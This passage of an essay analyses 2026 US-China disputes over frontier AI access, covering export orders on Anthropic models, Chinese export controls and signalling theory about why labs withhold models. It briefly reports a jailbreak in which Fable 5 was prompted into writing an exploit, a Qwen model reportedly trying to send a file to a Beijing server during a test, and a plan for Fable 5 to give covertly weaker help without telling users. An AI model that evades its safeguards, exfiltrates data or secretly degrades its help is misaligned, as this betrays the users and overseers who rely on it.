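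President Trump announced in a post that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The law firm Venable describes both posts in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

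Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own work.

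Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

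The appeals ruling counts against the view that Anthropic is an instrument of the American state. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national-security work. The government's complaint was that it could not rely on the company to obey. The label has also cost Anthropic business, which makes it unlikely that the dispute was staged.

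But the dispute was over Anthropic's bans on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons, and neither ban would stop an American agency from using Claude to look for weaknesses in a Chinese network. Anthropic opposes domestic surveillance because it considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, and it opposes autonomous weapons because it thinks AI is not yet reliable enough to control them safely.

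### Agencies that used Mythos anyway

From the start, the federal ban did not fully keep Anthropic's tools out of government. In mid-April, a little over a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House was discussing with the company how the government could use the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. The National Security Agency was already using the model. Axios pointed out that because the Defense Department oversees the NSA, the military was widening its use of Anthropic's tools while its lawyers argued in court that those tools were a threat.

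In June the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help it use Mythos. The agency gathers foreign intelligence and attacks foreign computer systems. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, presented the story as being about attacks. But the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026), working from the same report, wrote that it was unclear whether the agency was using the engineers or the model in active hacking. On 5 June RIA Novosti (2026), Russia's state news agency, carried the story under a headline about Anthropic helping American intelligence services.

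Some government use was plainly defensive. A US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). This is roughly what Anthropic says the model is for. It would give a foreign intelligence service only limited reassurance, since a model that can find flaws in classified American systems can presumably find them in other countries' systems.

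The feud and the collaboration are probably both real. Hegseth wanted a supplier that would accept his terms, while the NSA wanted the best available tool for finding flaws. The collaboration matters more to military planners in Beijing or Moscow, because withholding Mythos from the public did not keep it from the American government.

### The letter of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on testing the most advanced models before release. Testing was voluntary, and the Trump adviser David Sacks had made sure the order did not require licences. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on a single company.

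Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched them off for everyone that night.

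Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It warned that applying the same standard to every lab would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed giving the government that power in an essay published the day before.

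Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the authority it was using. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new steps. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to control such remote access as an export. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet his order covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

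### Why Washington did it

Officials gave several reasons, some of them anonymously. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, possibly within weeks. If so, Washington was following the same reasoning as Glasswing, but mainly to protect its own systems.

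The company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reran the tests on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, a Chinese spy could already get the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

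The government's fear had some basis. Anthropic admits that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and officials who have just seen a small bypass may reasonably wonder what else there is. Sacks also claimed that Amodei had refused to fix the problem when the administration raised it, and denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the order.

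Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, which was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, added that officials suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. That account comes from one unnamed person, who did not identify the group or explain how it got in, and Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their discussions. Tech Policy Press noted that the jailbreak was also in dispute, because a security researcher who had seen the work called it defensive research.

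The two sides also disagree about what happened before the launch. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Both accounts could be true if the testers and the White House had not talked to each other, but each source had a reason to blame the other side.

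The jailbreak is the best-supported trigger for the order, since Anthropic and the administration both describe it. But it does not explain why the order barred only foreigners. A jailbreak works just as well for a criminal in the United States, so a government worried only about the jailbreak would have stopped American sales too. Barring foreigners makes more sense if officials were worried about foreign intelligence services, or if export law was the fastest tool they had.

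### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed off until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers around the world got it back on 1 July.

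During the shutdown Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give chosen government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, set up teams for "shared government priorities", donate computing capacity, and show officials its threat reports before publication. If it kept that last promise, American officials saw its September report on Chinese-speaking hackers before anyone in China could.

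Some of this cooperation was not new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But a rival government could see that the company had resisted Washington in February and was promising it more help by July. Senior officials also described the approval in national terms. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick said his department had approved the model to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spoke of a "foundation of America First".

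Other details suggest that the government was not planning to hoard the model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that the June restrictions had cut off some of America's own spies. A government that wanted to reserve a weapon for itself would presumably have first made sure its intelligence agency could use it. Officials seem to have used a blunt power in haste, and they then spent two weeks making exceptions.

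The US government has also limited access without issuing an order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step. If it had not disclosed the request, outsiders could easily have mistaken the limited launch for the lab's own caution.

### How Chinese writers read the directive

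In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, published in the state-run China Daily, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared the directive to Cold War tactics and called the attempt to restrict AI with old export-control methods "both naive and futile". They blamed Washington, and described Anthropic as a company that was given an impossible instruction and took its models offline because it could not check who its users were.

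Yao Xu and Guo Borui, of Fudan University's AI governance centre, were harder on the company. In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), published on 15 June, they read the directive alongside Amodei's essay of 11 June and argue that his proposals serve Anthropic's commercial interests. They say compulsory testing, for example, would cost Anthropic little because it already does much of the work, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers would struggle to pay for it.

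Their political argument is that Amodei was trying to repair relations with the Trump administration by adopting its aims, such as tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies led by the United States. They point out that the essay proposes banning only the *domestic* use of fully autonomous weapons, and they reason that a person who feared such weapons for humanity's sake would want to ban them everywhere. On this reading, the directive showed Anthropic that tying itself to American strategy would not exempt it when the government decided to restrict its models.

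The point about weapons is a fair criticism of the essay, but it leaves out part of the record. No published account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon limits the company's ban on fully autonomous weapons to American soil, and Anthropic accepted the blacklist to keep the ban. Still, the Fudan analysis describes Anthropic as a company that courts state power for its own reasons and cannot control what it gets, rather than as a branch of the state. That description fits the events of June better than the idea that lab and government act as one.

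Chinese labs saw a sales opportunity. Knowledge Atlas, better known as Z.ai, wrote on social media that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the directive, though investors may have been responding to the new model it had also just released. Gordon (2026) reports the episode in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* and quotes an analyst who called the American decision "a great move for China".

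### Allies and other countries

The directive treated a Chinese intelligence officer and a British civil servant the same. Governments had been trying to get access to Mythos since the spring. Foreign Glasswing partners who had moved to Mythos 5 lost it after three days. Those still using Mythos Preview may have kept it, since Anthropic said its other models would keep running. On 30 June, after American organisations had got Mythos 5 back, the company was still negotiating with Washington over access for its international partners. An update the next day announced that access to both models was restored, but did not mention those partners.

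Britain was in the best position before the directive. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Fable 5's safeguards with Anthropic in the weeks before launch, as American officials had. That gave British officials early knowledge of the model and some influence over its safety, but no say over whether Britain could keep using it.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those partners, but the companies and public services it advises still depend on what it can pass on. Europe also has a commercial alternative in the French lab Mistral. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that governments would now consider models from Mistral, the Canadian firm Cohere and Chinese open-source developers. He thought no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.

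Japan and South Korea, both American allies with institutions in Glasswing, reacted differently. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. That would protect it from a quarrel between Washington and Anthropic, but Washington could still restrict its access, as OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 showed ten days after Gordon's report. South Korea has put more effort into its own models, with a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language ones. Sung Kim, the founder of the Korean start-up Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" and urged the country to become as self-reliant as it could.

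A government that builds its own model may end up with one much weaker at finding software flaws than the one it replaces. Open Chinese models are a cheap compromise between building a model and depending on an American one. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens at the time, about a fourteenth of Fable 5's price, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. A ministry that runs such a model on its own machines does not have to worry about losing access because of a letter from the Commerce Department.

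India, which is neither an American treaty ally nor a member of the Chinese camp, is exposed to US access controls through its companies. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian firm that has a partnership with Anthropic, will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. Under an order like June's, the foreign nationals among them would lose access to whichever models the US government named.

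According to an article reposted by the office of Rep. Liccardo, a member of Congress from California, the directive shook trust in American AI around the world. The evidence from allies fits that, but it is mostly statements made within days of the shutdown. Customers also got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks, and a government that threatens to build its own model may find it easier to keep buying from others.

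### What a lab can promise

A lab's promise covers only the lab's own decisions, which its government can override. Anthropic decided to sell Fable 5 worldwide, and the Commerce Department reversed the decision three days later. The courts may yet rule that Commerce Secretary Lutnick exceeded his powers, but a foreign hospital or bank cannot wait for the ruling.

Washington has shown much less power to make a lab do what it refuses to do. It punished Anthropic for its two bans, and an appeals court upheld part of the punishment, but Anthropic has kept the bans. A rival might therefore give some weight to a lab's promise not to build a certain weapon, and much less to a promise of access. If Anthropic offered Chinese hospitals the use of Mythos to check their systems, Beijing would have to ask whether the Commerce Department had agreed, and whether it would still agree next month.

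## How Washington reads Chinese release decisions

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, so even the American military can run them. Publishing them has not reassured Washington. Leading members of Congress describe China's free models as part of a plan to make the United States dependent, and they cite Beijing's reported interest in closing off some models as another part of that plan.

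### How China decides what to release

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The assessment is mainly political. In July 2026 one analyst wrote in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the government did not seem to be monitoring new models for hacking or biological capabilities. After Mythos, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, both without visible scrutiny. The analyst thought a lab with a really dangerous model would probably seek informal approval before releasing it, for fear of a later crackdown.

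In March 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in *Two Loops* that most Chinese labs publish their code and weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for the use of their best products.

Beijing started to reconsider this policy in the summer. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed people, described meetings in which the Commerce Ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, closed or open, including some not yet released. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers would only need to register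 basic open-source tools, but could not publish the most sensitive frontier models or could offer them only inside China.

On 16 October the ministry published a milder draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. It would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malware, and restrict the export of AI tools that help find software flaws. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported the ministry's explanation that a Chinese company exports technology if it installs a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad, but not if the customer only sends requests to the model through an app or a developer service. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies that want to open-source something new would get a licence almost automatically.

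Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could keep using restricted models as long as they did not hold a copy. This is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which barred foreigners from even using two Anthropic models.

The ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and away from malicious groups, and that the revision was routine and aimed at no country. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cited analysts who gave a second purpose, "preventing the outflow of core technologies". An American official reading both accounts sees a safety reason and a strategic one, much as a Chinese official does when reading Anthropic's Glasswing announcement.

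### Two models from the autumn

Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November without releasing the weights. This is a smaller change than Stan (2026) suggests in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, which contrasts the launch with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba had published the weights of a Max model only once before, with Qwen3.8-Max in August, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). Alibaba also plans to publish the smaller Qwen4 models.

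Anyone can buy access to Qwen4-Max, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so it is not withheld in the way Mythos Preview was. Alibaba sells it much as American labs sell most of their models. Alibaba's launch post does not mention publishing the model's weights, and it gives no commercial or protective reason for keeping them. Alibaba did say that it had removed training data aimed at attack skills but kept data on finding and repairing flaws.

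When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from training because it planned to publish the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's test of how well models exploit real software flaws. Kimi K3, the previous model, solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. The released K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

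The cuts look more deliberate, and less like a token gesture, when compared with the 85.7 per cent that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored on the same test. They made Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly worse at exploiting flaws than a model people could already download, when it would otherwise have been clearly better. Moonshot said it wanted roughly that result.

Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. Beijing had published its draft controls on malware and flaw-finding tools a week earlier, and the White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips. An American who distrusted Moonshot could attribute the cut to pressure from either government. Outsiders also cannot measure how much ability Moonshot removed, because the uncut version never left the company.

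### What officials and legislators say

Congress was suspicious of open Chinese models before Mythos. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported on DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed investors that January. CyberScoop quotes the committee's conclusion that DeepSeek's website and app were a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". That complaint applies to the online service, which sends users' data to China, but not to a company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers.

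By 2026 the concern had broadened from spying to dominance. *Two Loops*, a commission paper, argued that low prices spread Chinese models, wide use helps developers improve them, and better models then spread further. The commission called the result a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

The House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, went furthest. They published a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. In the foreword, they compare Chinese AI with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think AI models will be harder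 to trace than equipment, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

The committees have good evidence that US companies have adopted Chinese models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

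The chairs base their account of China's intentions partly on Chinese documents. They cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This is a policy, but many governments want their technology to have international influence. They also cite researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is much more incriminating, but it was written by academics and may not reflect what the cabinet intended.

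The chairs also treat closure as part of the strategy. They note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. They conclude that something cheap to adopt "can become costly to depend on". *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, makes the same point more crudely by comparing dependence to addiction.

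This theory is coherent, because a company that planned to trap its customers would start with low prices and raise them later, and a period of openness followed by restrictions fits that pattern. But an ordinary business that needed to recover its costs would do the same. Open weights also give a seller less control over its customers than Huawei's equipment or a model that runs on someone else's servers. Alibaba can refuse to provide its next model, but it cannot take back a copy of Qwen3.8-Max that a customer has already downloaded. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in one evening in June.

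The administration has been less alarmed, at least in public. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story, notes that the chairs published hours after President Trump returned from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which they hoped would discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing.

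### What analysts say

Analysts outside government disagree more about why Chinese labs publish their weights. Some hold views close to those of the chairs. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Smalley that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition because it was weaker at the frontier. Jason Hsu, a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, responded to the July talks in a New York Times essay, *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*. He wrote that the Chinese government had spent three years giving away its best AI and that this generosity "was always temporary".

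Hsu attributes the releases to the government, although the companies made and published the models. The Chinese trade newspaper that introduced Mythos as a product of "the United States" made the same slip. The distinction matters because a company may close a model simply to make money, whereas a government that had planned the closure all along would be carrying out a strategy.

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, made a more careful argument in June, warning that wide use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026). On this view, it hardly matters why a lab published its weights. The argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a hidden plan, but it also means that no Chinese lab could answer the concern by proving its good intentions.

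In July, ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider saw no coordinated national strategy to undercut Western AI companies but thought one might be emerging. Schneider pointed out that the heads of the leading Chinese labs sincerely believe in open source but also need revenue to pay for research, and that some labs had already closed models to make money. That explanation fits Qwen4-Max, which appeared four months later, at least as well as the addiction theory does.

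Schneider trusted Xi much less. Xi had just praised openness at an AI conference in Shanghai, and Schneider compared the speech to Xi's 2017 defence of free trade at Davos. In Schneider's account, Xi then used trade to coerce China's neighbours.

ChinaTalk's writers also estimated what would happen when a Chinese lab built its own Mythos. Schneider saw a 65 per cent chance of a staged release like Glasswing, with ministries and trusted companies getting access first. Another analyst thought an open release equally likely. Irene Zhang thought it most likely, at 45 per cent, that the state would keep the model secret. Zhang reasoned, among other things, that China had kept its nuclear weapons programme highly classified for years and that a model is easier to hide than a factory.

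Zhang also thought that Chinese leaders were genuinely worried about AI safety, and that this made an unrestricted release less likely. Zhang therefore expected both fear and ambition to lead to secrecy, and a foreign government would see the same secrecy whichever the motive.

### The act and the actor

Washington can therefore see a free Chinese model as an attempt to create dependence, and a restricted one as an attempt to exploit it. Chinese critics of Anthropic reason similarly. The Fudan analysts, for example, counted its caution as marketing whether it was profitable or costly. Governments may decide what they think of a rival before they interpret its releases.

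The chairs object to Chinese companies publishing weights, but they want American companies to publish more and the government to help build American open-weight models. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Hsu also wants more American open models, on a dependable schedule, but thinks an American ban would be a mistake.

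But part of the chairs' case is about publishing itself. They cite an American lab's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, only five months after Anthropic withheld that model. They add that anyone can strip out such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also describe break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A criminal could do the same with an equally capable open model from California. If this were the chairs' only objection, they would have reason to welcome Moonshot's cut and to worry about their own proposal for American open models.

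Their other objection is to Chinese control, and the evidence for it has little to do with any particular release. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which opened the inquiry in April, listed unauthorised distillation among its concerns. Two weeks earlier, Moolenaar's committee had published findings on chip smuggling in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). Mahmood, a witness before the committee that day, urged members to view Chinese labs' successes in the context of a state-backed campaign of theft.

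Other evidence concerns individual companies. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign firms. In October the Canadian lab Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open Qwen models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Cohere competes with Alibaba for customers who worry about their data going to China, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

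Someone who accepts this evidence can reasonably distrust both open and closed Chinese models, just as a Chinese official who has read Anthropic's May paper can reasonably distrust both Fable and Mythos. Distrusting both is not in itself a sign of prejudice. Ignoring differences between companies would look more like prejudice, since evidence against Z.ai is not evidence against Moonshot.

The chairs write that the developers of these models increasingly "answer to Beijing", so even an honest company would have to obey its government. Chinese officials can say the same of Anthropic and cite the June order as an example.

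## Why withholding a model is weak evidence of motive

By late 2026, officials and legislators in Beijing and Washington had attributed hostile motives to the other country's release decisions. Prejudice may explain part of this, but even an unprejudiced official would struggle to infer a lab's motive from its decisions. Outsiders see only what the lab does, and a lab that fears its own model and a lab that wants to keep an advantage both have good reasons to withhold a model. Economists and political scientists have studied similar problems involving job applicants and armies since the 1970s.

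### How an act can reveal a motive

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell able workers from less able ones before hiring them. The workers know which kind they are, but the employer does not. Signalling theorists call this kind of hidden fact about a sender its type. Here the sender is the lab and its type is its motive. A rival government wants to know whether the lab is cautious or seeking an advantage.

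Asking applicants whether they are able does not help, because a less able applicant can say yes as easily as anyone else. The answer is cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker whether it is true or false. A lab's statement that it withheld a model for safety is also cheap talk, though it may well be true.

The employer can learn more from education, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able workers find it easier. In Spence's example, each unit of study costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has completed 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who studied would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they get without studying. An able worker who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only able workers study, so the employer can identify them. This is a separating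 outcome, in which senders of different types act differently and so reveal their types.

Now suppose that half the workers are able and the employer asks for only 0.4 units of study, paying 1.5 to workers who meet this requirement and 1 to the rest. Everyone studies, because even a less able worker ends up with 1.1 by studying, which is more than 1. This is called a pooling outcome, and the employer learns nothing from it about who is able. Spence showed that a requirement like this can persist even though it serves no function.

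Restricting access to AI models could become an expected practice among leading labs. OpenAI launched a restricted cyber model a month after Anthropic did. If the other leading labs did the same, a lab that did not would look reckless, so labs would restrict access whatever their motives.

A costly signal is an act that reveals motive because a sender with another motive would not find it worthwhile. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states signal their intentions, that the act must require a sacrifice from a hypothetical dishonest sender. An honest lab's act can therefore be convincing even if the lab gives up nothing, as long as a dishonest lab would have to give up too much to do the same. A rival learns nothing about motive from even a large sacrifice if a dishonest lab would make it too.

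*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies the same reasoning to AI companies, using two examples from biology. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which is hard to do unless it is agile. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can be brightly coloured too. Withholding a model is more like the frog's colouring than the gazelle's jump, because an advantage-seeking lab can easily do it too.

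A rival government also gets less feedback than Spence's employer, who eventually finds out how productive each worker is and corrects any mistake. A government that decides not to trust a lab may never learn whether it was right. Spence described a similar problem in hiring, where an employer whose beliefs drive a group of people out of a job market gets no experience of them that could change those beliefs.

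### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured how often cautious and advantage-seeking labs withhold models.

Suppose a rival government starts with a probability of 0.30 that a lab is cautious and 0.70 that it is advantage-seeking. It thinks a cautious lab with a dangerous model would withhold it with probability 0.9, and an advantage-seeking lab would do so with probability 0.8. The lab then withholds the model. The government's new belief that the lab is cautious is

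(0.30 × 0.9) ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

The government has seen exactly what it would expect from a cautious lab, and its belief has hardly moved.

Next, the lab shares the model's security findings with the rival's own defenders. It might, for example, tell Chinese banks about flaws in the software they use before the flaws become public. The government thinks a cautious lab would do this with probability 0.6, and an advantage-seeking one with probability 0.05, because sharing would give away much of the advantage. Starting from 0.325, the unrounded result of the first step, its belief becomes

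(0.325 × 0.6) ÷ (0.325 × 0.6 + 0.675 × 0.05) = 0.195 ÷ 0.229 ≈ 0.85.

Each update depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. The ratio is 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125, for withholding and 0.6 to 0.05, or 12, for sharing. Sharing alone would have raised the belief from 0.30 to 0.84, so withholding the model added about one percentage point to the final figure.

If the lab had released the model to everyone, the government's estimate of the probability that it is cautious would have dropped from 0.30 to 0.18. On these numbers, withholding a model does little to show that a lab is careful, though releasing it would be fairly good evidence that the lab is not. If the lab withheld the model and then declined to share its findings, the estimate would also fall, to 0.17.

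Anthropic's position is somewhere between sharing and refusing. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* page promises to share what it learns "so the whole industry can benefit", and Chinese defenders can use whatever it publishes. But Anthropic refused the Chinese request for access in Singapore, and its partners can learn of flaws before the public does. A Chinese official could reasonably give the promise some weight, though much less than they would give early warnings to Chinese banks.

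The calculation assumes that once the government knows a lab's motive, learning that the lab withheld a model doesn't change how likely it thinks the lab is to share findings. That could be false, because an advantage-seeking lab that withheld its model as a show of restraint might share some findings as part of the same show. If the government thought that an advantage-seeking lab that had withheld its model would share with probability 0.2, its final belief would be 0.59 instead of 0.85.

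### Why both kinds of lab withhold

The example's result depends on 0.9 and 0.8 being close together, so the argument that withholding is weak evidence has to be based on what an advantage-seeking lab would want.

A lab that withholds a model can still run it, sell it to chosen customers and let its government use it, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. A lab seeking an advantage would lose none of these uses by keeping the model from the public. Withholding a model therefore differs from destroying missiles, which a state can no longer fire afterward.

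Limits on copying a model also hold back competitors. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a business analysis written just after the June export order, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-source developers, mostly Chinese, then distil into cheap commodities. Even a lab with no interest in safety would have reason to keep its best model from those developers.

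Anthropic's limit on helping others build frontier models shows how hard it is to separate the two motives, because readers who agree about what the rule did still disagree about why Anthropic made it. Under the original rule, Fable 5 would have deliberately given weaker help with such requests without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Stratechery took the rule as proof that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be building frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's reasons fully legitimate but allowed that they might be partly competitive.

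Broad safeguards are just as ambiguous. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with Fable 5's safeguards at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A careful lab would rather block too much than too little, but so would a lab that wanted to reserve the strongest abilities for its partners.

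A lab may also keep the details of an unrepaired flaw secret either to stop criminals from using them or to save them for possible use by itself or its government. The hashes that Anthropic published for unrepaired flaws can prove when it knew about them, but not whom else it told.

Neither probability in the example is 1, because each kind of lab sometimes has reason to release. A cautious lab might decide that defenders everywhere need the model more than attackers do. An advantage-seeking lab might want market share or data on how people use its product, which it would give up by withholding the model. In Stratechery's view, the labs subsidise their subscriptions partly to get such data, and it cites an estimate that a $200 Claude plan buys $8,000 worth of use.

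### The revenue a lab gives up

Anthropic's defenders could argue that Beijing should look at what withholding the model cost the company. For nine weeks in the spring of 2026, the public could not buy Anthropic's best model. The company also promised free use to its partners and $4 million to open-source security organisations. Defenders could say that a company that cared only about money would have sold the model to everyone.

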